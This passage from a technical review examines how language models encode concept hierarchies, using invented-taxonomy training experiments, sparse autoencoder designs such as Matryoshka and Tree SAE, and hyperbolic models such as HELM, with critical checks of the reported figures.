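The most convincing control removed the shared properties and kept the probe and control facts. The target's sibling still had $P$, but nothing in the text marked the two as siblings. The advantage disappeared, so the shared properties must have caused it, rather than something about the names or the sentences. Experiments on familiar categories such as dogs and corgis can't establish this as directly.

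The theory of linear networks predicts the effect. For the 48 shared facts, the singular values are 5.29 for what all eight entities have in common, 3.46 for the top split, 2 for each of the two splits below, and 0 for the splits between siblings. After learning these facts, a linear network would extend a new property to the sibling at full strength, to the two next-closest entities at 0.37 of that strength, and to the other four at 0.14. The induction advantage tests only part of this prediction because it averages over all six control properties. It shows that inference is stronger between siblings, but not whether it also weakens from the second level to the third.

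### Recovering the tree

The models' representations reflect all three levels of the tree. Sobotka and colleagues took the vector at the last token of each entity's name, from layer 8 of 12 in Pythia 160M and layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B. The average cosine similarity between two entities' vectors was higher the more levels the entities shared.

They then tried to rebuild the tree by clustering. Their algorithm pairs the eight entities to minimize the total distance within pairs, then pairs the pairs, and so on until one group remains. The resulting tree matched the true one perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M. The same procedure failed before the models were given the invented facts.

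The algorithm always produces a balanced binary tree, so only the grouping of entities within it is evidence. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in $105 \times 3 = 315$ ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely, although the published trees come from a single run. However, a table of which entities occur with which properties would give the same tree. As with the tree-like patterns that *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives from counts, the result shows that models learn this structure but doesn't show that they go beyond it.

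### Size, forgetting and conflicting taxonomies

Models that had already trained for longer on ordinary text generally acquired a larger induction advantage. The advantage tended to fall with model size from Pythia 70M to Pythia 2.8B, and it was lower in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B, although all sizes saw the same invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorize the separate facts so quickly that they have less need to compress them into categories, and they found that the larger Pythia models did memorize faster. The linear theory has a similar trade-off, since the network in the four-item example extends facts less once it can distinguish siblings. But each model kept the learning rate from its own original training, so size was not the only difference. Larger models might also catch up if they saw more of the invented text.

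When the facts about the invented taxonomy stopped at step 5,000 and ordinary training continued, both the memorized facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps.

In another experiment, the models learned one taxonomy and then a second one that put the same names into different groups. They gradually lost the first grouping and learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first. The first grouping would have faded anyway, so its loss alone doesn't show that the second overwrote it. The weaker learning of the second is better evidence of interference, but to attribute it to the conflict we would need a comparison with models that first learned a taxonomy of unrelated names.

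The prompt could also override what the models had learned. Sobotka and colleagues first trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone, then gave the new properties only in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models generalized the new properties according to the learned categories. When the prompt grouped entities differently, the models came to follow that grouping as the examples accumulated. This is useful if a user wants to apply a new classification, but a misleading document can also displace a correct classification that the model has learned.

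### Definite classes or shared properties

The models could produce all of these results without a discrete ontology, by representing each entity as a summary of its properties. Entities with more properties in common would then have more similar vectors, which would explain the clusters and the inferences. The categories also have no names in the text, so there is no parent concept whose vector could be tested for direction or membership.

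Sobotka and colleagues point out that a label such as "is an animal" would formally be one more shared property. But if we learn only that a ruper is an animal, we can infer everything that holds for all animals, whereas we should be able to infer little from one shared property among many. The invented tree can't distinguish these two accounts of the label, because every member of a category has all of the category's properties. The accounts would differ for a made-up penguin, which belongs to a category but lacks some of its typical properties. In the linear theory, an item's position along a distinction is a weighted sum of its properties, so such an entity would be a less typical member.

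Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested the special role of the label more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. These included explicit statements that "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals). They either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on the documents or put documents in its prompt.

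The trained model did better than chance when a question reversed a stated relation, for example by asking what abmes include. Lampinen and colleagues note that other facts may have helped, since a model can associate eagles with birds if the text also says that eagles have wings. With the documents in the prompt, the model did better on reversals and on two-step inferences, such as concluding that gruds are warm-blooded because abmes are.

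The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents stated only the parent. All other properties had to be inferred from that one link, as a discrete ontology should allow. Performance stayed poor after training, and putting the documents in the prompt helped very little. The prompt result is less certain because, for their largest data sets, Lampinen and colleagues included only one document in eight, which may have left out the one fact needed. The training result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the model inherited properties mainly when several facts supported the same conclusion, even though models often extend a made-up property from a real category to its members.

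The small tree also makes learning easier than it would be in practice. Its categories have no exceptions or overlaps, and the facts appeared in every training batch. When Sobotka and colleagues tried sparser text, the models failed to memorize even the stated facts. They also did a run with the much larger batches of Pythia's original training, where the invented text was only about 0.1 percent of the tokens. The same ordering of probabilities appeared, but more slowly and with lower values.

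Noise could matter more than size. For categories that don't overlap, Saxe and colleagues calculate a coherence

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}},$$

where the category has $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items and $K_f$ of the $N_f$ properties, $p$ is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and $q$ is the chance of any other pairing of item and property. A linear network learns the category only if $\mathcal{C}$ is above 1. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$. A category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 20 typical properties the coherence is 0.63, and the network doesn't find the category at all. Sobotka and colleagues expect a noisier taxonomy to weaken their effect rather than reverse it, but if language models have a similar threshold, some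 real categories would leave no effect to measure.

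## Extracting a hierarchy without labels

The tests so far all begin with a taxonomy from WordNet, mathematics or the experimenters. A sparse autoencoder uses only the model's representations. It breaks each one into a few features, which researchers then search for concepts and parent-child pairs. This can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label. But several of the newer autoencoders have a tree built into their design, so a tree in their output may not come from the model.

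### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a model's representation of a token at some layer. The autoencoder computes a list of activations $f(x)$, one per feature, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f(x) + b_d.$$

The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. There are many more features than entries in $x$. For Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, a large autoencoder may have 65,536 features. Training minimizes

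$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activation so that only a few dozen features are active for a typical token. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

These formulas don't relate features to one another, so "beagle", "dog" and "animal" would be three unconnected features. The penalty on activation also discourages the use of the broader features, because reconstructing the representation of a beagle from all three takes three activations, while a single beagle feature that already contains the dog and animal directions takes one.

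In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrow ones in a larger autoencoder. A feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. This is often harmless. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two easily recognized features, one for tokens that start with a capital L and one for tokens that start with a lowercase l. They also found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption. The broad feature still looks intact, but it doesn't activate on some of its members because narrower features activate in its place.

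### Why "starts with S" can be inactive on "snake"

Suppose a model has a direction $s$ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction $n$ for everything else about the word "snake", both of length one. It represents "snake" as $s + n$. To keep things simple, let it represent "sun" as just $s$. We would like one feature for each direction. But Chanin and colleagues consider a whole family of solutions, with $\delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1:

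| Feature | Activation depends on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta n$ | $s$ |
| "Snake" | $n$ | $n + \delta s$ |

For "snake", the first feature's activation is $(s - \delta n)^\top(s + n) = 1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (n + \delta s) = s + n,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The total activation, however, is $2 - \delta$. Training therefore pushes $\delta$ toward 1, where the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "snake" and the "snake" feature supplies the letter itself. For "sun" nothing changes, so anyone who inspects the first feature on ordinary examples will think it detects the letter reliably. (Many autoencoders fix the length of each feature's direction at 1. The "snake" feature then needs an activation of 1.41, because $n + s$ is longer than $n$, but this is still cheaper than 2.)

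Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow feature occurred only together with a broader one, the autoencoder absorbed the broader one. A milder form of absorption appeared even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5 percent of the time. This matters for real taxonomies because a text can mention a dog without strongly activating a model's idea of an animal.

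The researchers measured this in Gemma 2 2B using the word "short". In one autoencoder, feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's cosine. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching off feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off had little effect, so the model uses the letter information in the "short" feature.

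The same group found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known, but they are not a taxonomy of things. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to a taxonomy. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

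A missing parent feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the parent concept. After absorption, the child's direction contains the parent's but not vice versa. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to recover hierarchies.

### Nested reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to rebuild the representation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on:

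$$\mathcal L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only. A further term revives features that have stopped activating. The version for Gemma 2 2B used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "snake" is in a later one. When the first group has to reconstruct $s + n$ alone, the squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" feature is active and 2 if it is not. The nested loss therefore adds a penalty for absorption, but only across groups. If both features are in the same group, they are always available together, and the loss doesn't discourage absorption between them. The first group also tends to learn whatever features reduce the error most over the training text. These are usually common features, which are not necessarily general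 concepts.

With 40 active features per token, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. The reconstruction explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer. This is a good trade-off for anyone who needs reliable broad features. But the output is still a list. Its group boundaries show roughly how general a feature is, but not which parent it belongs to.

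### Extraction one step at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change how the autoencoder selects features. A standard one computes all activations at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, which picks the feature that best matches the representation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder $r$:

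$$j = \arg\max_i\, d_i^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j^\top r)\, d_j.$$

The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just removed. If a dog's representation is two units of "animal" plus one perpendicular unit of what distinguishes dogs from other animals, the first step removes "animal" and the second finds the dog-specific component. This suits representations in which each level of the hierarchy adds a component perpendicular to the one above.

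It doesn't rule out absorption, though. Suppose the autoencoder has also learned a single direction for the whole dog representation, $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ in these coordinates. Its dot product with the representation is 2.24, compared with 2 for "animal", so the algorithm picks it first and finishes in one step.

Costa and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on the same artificial data, which had a known tree of 20 concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Two standard autoencoders merged children with their parents, though they kept the similarities between siblings. The Matryoshka autoencoder separated the levels but made siblings look more opposed than they were. The matching pursuit autoencoder recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, as long as siblings weren't too similar.

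### A small autoencoder inside each feature

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, by Mark Muchane, Kiho Park and others, makes the hierarchy explicit. It builds on Park's theory that a child concept's vector is the parent's vector plus a component of its own. Each top-level feature $j$ therefore comes with a small autoencoder $g_j$ for its children:

$$\hat x = \sum_{j \in K} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\, g_j(V_j x) \right).$$

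$K$ is the set of 32 active top-level features, with activations $z_j$ and directions $d_j$. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the representation to four or eight dimensions, and $U_j$ maps the result back. Each small autoencoder runs only if its parent feature is active, and only one of its 16 or 64 child features can be active at a time. The training loss includes a smaller penalty for the error in reconstructing the representation from the parent features alone, for the same reason as in the Matryoshka design.

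On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed representations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features and showed less absorption. It also shared more features between languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the last token of each version. The English and French sets differed by 8.4 features on average, out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

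The better reconstruction is unsurprising, since each top-level feature has at least 16 more features to draw on. The examples show that the parent-child pairs are often not taxonomic. A "marriage" feature has children for engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" feature has one for Stanford. A divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. The design finds a topic and its details, which may or may not be a concept and its kinds.

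### Tree SAE and the test for a parent

None of these methods settles when two features count as parent and child. The usual rule is activation coverage: the parent must be active on nearly every token where the child is. Formally, the pair passes if

$$\frac{\#\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}} > \tau,$$

where $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the activations of parent and child, # counts tokens, and $\tau$ is a threshold close to 1. The rule has the right asymmetry, because a feature for animals can cover one for dogs without the reverse being true.

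*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the coverage rule also accepts pairs of features with nothing in common. Its main example is feature 1343 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GPT-2 small, which responds to expressions of time such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. The rule gives this feature three children. Two are more specific time features, one of them for Monday, but the third, feature 15275, responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature is weakly active on those political words, and the pair passes because the rule counts any activation above zero. Very common features cause a similar problem. Feature 3098 of another autoencoder is active on 20 percent of tokens and has no recognizable meaning, yet it covers most of the interpretable features perfectly.

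Their remedy is a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child is active from all others, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child concept. The score is

$$S = \min\left( d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p \right),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions that child and parent add to the reconstruction. Both must point partly toward the child concept. If the true direction for Monday were 0.6 of the time direction plus 0.8 of a perpendicular Monday direction, the score would be 0.6. The politics feature scores much lower because the time direction contributes little to political words.

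The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. A feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the Monday direction slightly better than the time feature does, but it fails on coverage. In effect, the reconstruction condition tests how close two features are, while coverage tests the direction of the relation between them. Requiring both is a sensible minimum for a parent-child pair, though a topic and its details could also pass.

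### How Tree SAE builds its tree

Tree SAE arranges its features in two or four layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer or at the root. A gate enforces coverage:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is the root or is active},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the reconstruction condition, the design uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka one, in which the first layer has to reconstruct the representation alone, the first two have to do so together, and so on.

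Cao, Nhat and colleagues argue mathematically that this loss makes parents point toward their children's concepts, but their argument establishes less than they suggest. It covers only one parent and one child. When their directions are perpendicular, the loss after training is approximately $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$, where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the two dot products in the score above. An unrelated parent ($S_p = 0$, $S_c = 1$) gives a loss of 1, so training does discourage the politics case. But the loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, where the parent has become the child's concept and the child adds nothing. A parent with several different children can't become all of their concepts, which probably explains why the method works better than the argument implies. Some pairs in the finished trees still violate the condition.

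Because of the gate, a child whose parent is rarely active gets few chances to learn and may stop being active at all. Tree SAE therefore reassigns children during training. A parent's capacity $C_p$ is the total reconstruction error on the tokens where it is active. If the parent has $k_p$ children, each gets a payoff of $C_p / k_p$. The algorithm assigns children one at a time, each to the parent where its payoff would be largest, to make the smallest payoff as large as possible. For example, if three parents have capacities of 12, 6 and 3 and there are seven children to assign, the parents get four, two and one, and every payoff is 3.

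Reassignment moves only features that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. It first happens after 3,000 training steps, and the intervals between reassignments then lengthen to at most 10,000 steps. Halfway through training, all features that are still inactive move to the root, where no gate applies. In a test on a four-layer tree, reassignment cut the share of inactive features to almost zero, while 8 percent of the third layer stayed inactive without it. The paper still lists a high number of inactive features as a limitation of the method.

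The procedure places an inactive feature wherever there is error to reduce, regardless of meaning, and the feature then learns whatever is useful there. The number of children a concept has in the finished tree therefore depends on its training error, not on how many kinds of that concept the model distinguishes.

### What Tree SAE achieved

The main experiments used autoencoders with 24,576 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with between 32 and 80 features active per token. To count valid pairs, Cao, Nhat and colleagues sampled 100 fairly common parent features from each autoencoder and looked up their children in the tree or by coverage. They trained a probe for each child and checked whether parent and child were both among the five features closest to the probe's direction.

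| Measure | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Valid parent-child pairs | Tree SAE well ahead of all others |
| Absorption and splitting | Tree SAE and Matryoshka about equal, then standard, then matching pursuit |
| Reconstruction | Matching pursuit best, then Tree SAE, then Matryoshka and standard |

The first row is the least independent evidence, because the same paper proposed the criterion and designed an autoencoder to meet it, and the gate guarantees coverage for every assigned pair. The absorption result is better evidence because it uses the existing first-letter test. Matching the Matryoshka design on that test while reconstructing representations more accurately is a real improvement. Matching pursuit scored poorly on absorption, so success on a small artificial tree may not carry over to a language model.

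The paper also reports that children of the same parent are active together less than 3 percent of the time, and presents this as a sign of diversity. But in the sparsest two-layer version, only about 6 second-layer features are active alongside 26 first-layer ones, so two siblings would seldom be active together in any case.

### Supplying the taxonomy in advance

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from a given tree instead of trying to discover one, and use it to explain how an image gets its label. They take the tree from WordNet for the ImageNet photo collection and from a language model for CIFAR-100, another image collection.

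They use CLIP, a model that produces comparable vectors for images and text. The vector for a class such as cat is the average over images of cats, and the vector for a parent is the average of its children's vectors. The dictionary then contains the differences between each concept and its parent, so that an image of a cat is approximately

$$x \approx \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal}).$$

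Ordinary matching pursuit could select both "animal" and "vehicle" for this image. The hierarchical version starts at the root and, at each step, considers only the children of the concept it just chose. Because an early mistake would make every later choice wrong, the search keeps several partial paths, up to 32 for ImageNet, and drops those that leave the largest remainder.

The method assumes hierarchical orthogonality and equally spaced siblings, and Nguyen and colleagues ask how many dimensions this takes. For a tree of depth $L$ in which each parent has $b$ children, the answer is at least

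$$d \ge L + b - 1.$$

To see why, take a parent at depth $l$. Each of its children must satisfy one linear equation for the parent and one for every ancestor up to the root, which makes $l + 1$ equations and leaves $d - l - 1$ dimensions. Placing $b$ points at equal distances from one another takes $b - 1$ dimensions, as a triangle takes two and a tetrahedron three. So $d - l - 1 \ge b - 1$, and the condition is strictest for the deepest parents, where $l = L - 1$. The WordNet tree for ImageNet has a depth of 14 and at most 25 children per parent, so it needs 38 dimensions, and CLIP has 768. (The count assumes a nonzero vector for the root. The method itself sets the root to zero, which removes one equation and lowers the minimum to 37.)

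The bound is easy to meet because it considers one path at a time and lets different branches reuse the same dimensions. It shows that the geometry is possible in CLIP, but it isn't evidence that CLIP has it. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the angles and found the differences between child and parent close to perpendicular to the parent. Much of this follows from the averaging, as it did with Park and colleagues' complete word lists. If a parent's vector $a$ is the average of its children's vectors $a_j$, then

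$$\sum_j (a_j - a)^\top a = 0$$

for any set of children, including a cat, a truck and a teapot. Only the variation among individual children could be informative.

On all three image collections, the hierarchical search recovered the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods, with similar classification accuracy. When there were few training images per class, it also classified more accurately. Part of its advantage on paths comes from the fact that it can't return two branches at once. Running the same search with the classes shuffled among the leaves would show how much of the gain depends on having the right taxonomy. As the authors acknowledge, a faulty taxonomy can lead to faulty explanations. The result is useful for explaining a classifier's labels, but it doesn't show whether CLIP organizes images this way on its own.

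### Is the tree in the model or in the extractor?

Methods that work without labels may also impose the hierarchy they find, though less obviously. Tree SAE gives every feature exactly one parent and has a fixed number of layers. Muchane and colleagues' design gives every top-level feature the same number of children. Both would return a tree even for input with no hierarchy. They also treat a feature as either active or not, so weak activation on "Republican" counts as much as strong activation on "Monday", which can make membership look sharper than it is. Costa and colleagues say they built their autoencoder to suit one kind of structure and that it may work poorly on others.

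Artificial data provide the most direct check because the right answer is known. Existing tests mostly check whether an extractor finds a tree when the data contain one. It is just as important to run the extractor on data without a tree, such as features that occur independently. The number of convincing parent-child pairs it still reports is the baseline for results on a real model.

A second baseline is a network with random weights. Muchane and colleagues avoided general automatic interpretability scores, citing a 2025 paper that found them misleading, "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". If a Tree SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had nearly as many valid pairs as one trained on the real GPT-2, the pairs would reflect the text and the extractor, not anything the model had learned. Vectors computed from word counts would be a stricter comparison.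 Cao, Nhat and colleagues report neither comparison.

They also don't report whether the same tree appears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. It may not, because *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. Researchers could test this by matching features between two runs by the similarity of their directions, then counting how often a matched child has a matched parent, compared with trees whose parents have been shuffled. If agreement were low, they couldn't treat any single tree as the model's own. High agreement would be less conclusive, because a bias in the autoencoder's design can also recur across runs. For example, in Costa and colleagues' artificial data, the Matryoshka autoencoder's distortion of siblings was typical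 over ten runs. Agreement between extractors with different designs would be stronger evidence.

Even a stable tree might describe information that the model doesn't use. The experiment on "short" offers a good way to test this, because it removed only the parent's direction from a child feature and then measured a specific ability. For a taxonomy, researchers could remove the "animal" direction from a "dog" feature and check whether the model stops treating dogs as animals but still predicts that they bark.

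## Imposing a hierarchy through curved space

A tree-shaped autoencoder leaves the language model itself unchanged. Other researchers change the space in which a model represents concepts from flat (Euclidean) to hyperbolic, where distances resemble distances along a tree. They hope this will make it easier for the model to arrange concepts by generality, with animal near the center and beagle farther out.

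### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

A tree in which every concept has two children has 1,024 concepts at depth 10 and about a million at depth 20. Suppose we draw it with the root at the center and every other concept at a distance from the root equal to its depth. In a flat plane, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $2\pi r$, which is 63 at radius 10 and 126 at radius 20, so the concepts soon crowd together. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is $2\pi \sinh r$, which is about 69,000 at radius 10 and 1.5 billion at radius 20. It grows exponentially with radius, just as the number of concepts grows exponentially with depth.

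The Poincaré ball is a map that fits all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, a survey, give the distance between two points as

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right).$$

The denominator shrinks toward zero near the edge of the ball, so a small step on the map covers a long distance there. Take two points at radius 0.9, in directions at right angles to each other. The squared gap between them on the map is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and therefore

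$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2 \times 1.62}{0.19^2}\right) = \operatorname{arcosh}(90.75) = 5.20.$$

Each point is 2.94 from the center, so a detour through the center has length 5.89, and the shortest path is 88 percent as long. In flat space, the ratio for two points at a right angle and equally far from the center is always 71 percent. On a tree it would be 100 percent, because a path between branches must pass through their closest common ancestor.

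The match with a tree improves farther from the center. At radius 0.99, the shortest path is 93 percent as long as the detour. *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, derives a limit on how much shorter than the detour the shortest path can be. For a right angle, the limit is about 0.69, however far out the points lie. Near the center, hyperbolic space is almost flat, so a model that keeps all its vectors there gets almost no benefit from the curvature.

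### From lists of nouns to text encoders

In 2017, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela introduced Poincaré embeddings, which represent each WordNet noun as a point in the Poincaré ball. Training pulls linked nouns together and pushes random pairs apart. They tested the embeddings by withholding some links between nouns and their ancestors and trying to recover them from distance. Alvarado quotes the mean average precision, which is 1 if all true relatives rank above all other nouns. With five dimensions, the score was 0.825 for hyperbolic distance and 0.024 for flat distance. A flat model that also learned an offset between the two nouns scored 0.545.

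This is a large advantage, but the task was to restore missing links among known nouns, and a withheld link such as dog to animal could be inferred from dog to mammal and mammal to animal. Five dimensions are also very few. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) cites a 2021 result that flat embeddings with many dimensions represent trees like WordNet's competitively. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so making room for a hierarchy is a weaker reason to curve their space.

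Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, so it can't show which concept includes the other. In 2018, Octavian Ganea and colleagues added entailment cones. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the center, and the concept's descendants have to lie inside that cone. "Dog" can then lie in the cone of "animal" without "animal" lying in the cone of "dog".

A table of learned coordinates covers only the nouns it was trained on. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024), by Yuan He and others, addresses this by retraining text encoders so that their output lies in a Poincaré ball. One loss pulls related concepts together, and another puts parents closer to the center than their children. The encoder can then position a name that was not in the taxonomy. Because it learns the hierarchy from labeled parent-child pairs, good results show that an encoder can learn a taxonomy, but not that it would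 learn one from ordinary text.

### HELM: a language model in hyperbolic space

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, trained language models that stay in hyperbolic space from the word vectors to the last layer. They use another map, the Lorentz model, which adds one coordinate to an ordinary vector $x_s$. For curvature $-c$, the extra coordinate is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\lVert x_s\rVert^2 + 1/c}.$$

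A layer can transform $x_s$ with an ordinary matrix and then recompute $x_t$, which keeps the result in the space.

Attention normally compares vectors by dot product. HELM uses hyperbolic distance instead and gives more weight to closer vectors. It also has to average vectors differently. With equal weights, the average of two points is the midpoint of the shortest path between them. For the two points at distance 2.94 from the center, that midpoint is 0.87 from the center. Averaging their displacements from the center, as some other hyperbolic networks do, would put it 2.08 from the center. Alvarado notes that moving toward the center may help when a task depends on the two concepts' shared ancestor and hurt when it depends on their differences.

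HELM has two versions. HELM-D is a standard dense network with hyperbolic parts. HELM-MICE is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through one shared feed-forward network and two others chosen from a larger set. Each expert has its own curvature, initially between −0.1 and −2. He and colleagues chose this design because the local curvature they measured in existing models' token vectors varied widely. They also built hyperbolic versions of standard components for word position, normalization and memory-efficient attention.

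HELM-D has 115 million parameters in six layers. HELM-MICE has two versions, one with 120 million parameters, six layers and four experts per layer, and one with a billion parameters, 16 layers and eight experts per layer. The training text was English Wikipedia, about five billion tokens. For comparison, He and colleagues trained flat models with the architectures of Llama and DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, matching the HELM models in size, training text and tokenizer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with a column for the score expected from guessing.

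| Benchmark | Guessing | Llama design, 115M | HELM-D, 115M | DeepSeek design, 120M | HELM-MICE, 120M | DeepSeek design, 1B | HELM-MICE, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23.8 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
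| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| Average | 24.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.9 |

He and colleagues claim gains of up to 4 percent, but that figure comes from one comparison, OpenBookQA at 120 million parameters. The average gains are 0.7, 1.4 and 1.0 points. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, a 4-point difference between them is only about 1.5 times the standard error of that difference.

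A more serious problem is that all six models score about as well as guessing. The best average is 0.9 points above chance, and the three flat models are slightly below chance. On MMLU, the gap between HELM-D and the Llama design is probably not noise, since the test has about 14,000 questions and Alvarado quotes three-run averages of 25.6 and 23.4. But a score reliably below 25 suggests that a model favors certain answer positions, because a model that only lacked knowledge would score 25. The gap may therefore reflect this preference rather than reasoning.

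He and colleagues also trained a 120-million-parameter version in which every expert had curvature −1. It averaged 23.7, between the flat model's 22.8 and HELM-MICE's 24.2. They write that it beat the flat model on all five benchmarks, but in their table it scored 23.5 on MMLU, below the flat model's 24.2.

Higher scores would not show that curvature caused the improvement, because HELM also changes how attention compares and averages vectors. A better control would keep HELM's architecture and set the curvature close to zero. The published abstract of *HELM* also claims better modeling of semantic hierarchy, but none of the five benchmarks tests whether a model places dog under animal.

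### Curving an existing model

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$.

A hyperbolic version is hard to build. Many hyperbolic layers move their input to a flat space that touches the curved one at the center, do ordinary arithmetic there, and move the result back. In consecutive layers, the second layer's first step undoes the first layer's last step. Alvarado shows that a stack of these layers computes the same thing as a flat network with one change of coordinates at each end. Yang, B B and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, avoid this cancellation with HypLoRA, which applies the correction directly in hyperbolic space. They report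 clear improvements over other fine-tuning methods on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, neither of which tests a taxonomy.

Yang and colleagues' evidence that token vectors are already hierarchical is less convincing. In Llama 3 8B, function words such as "to" and "is" have an average vector length of 0.35. Category nouns such as "animal" and "fruit" average 0.50, and specific words such as "dog" and "apple" average 0.57. But words in these groups also appear an average of about 4,900, 290 and 100 times, respectively, in the text they analyzed. "To" has one of the shortest vectors but isn't a parent concept of any other word, so frequency could explain the order. A fair test would compare parent and child words that are equally common.

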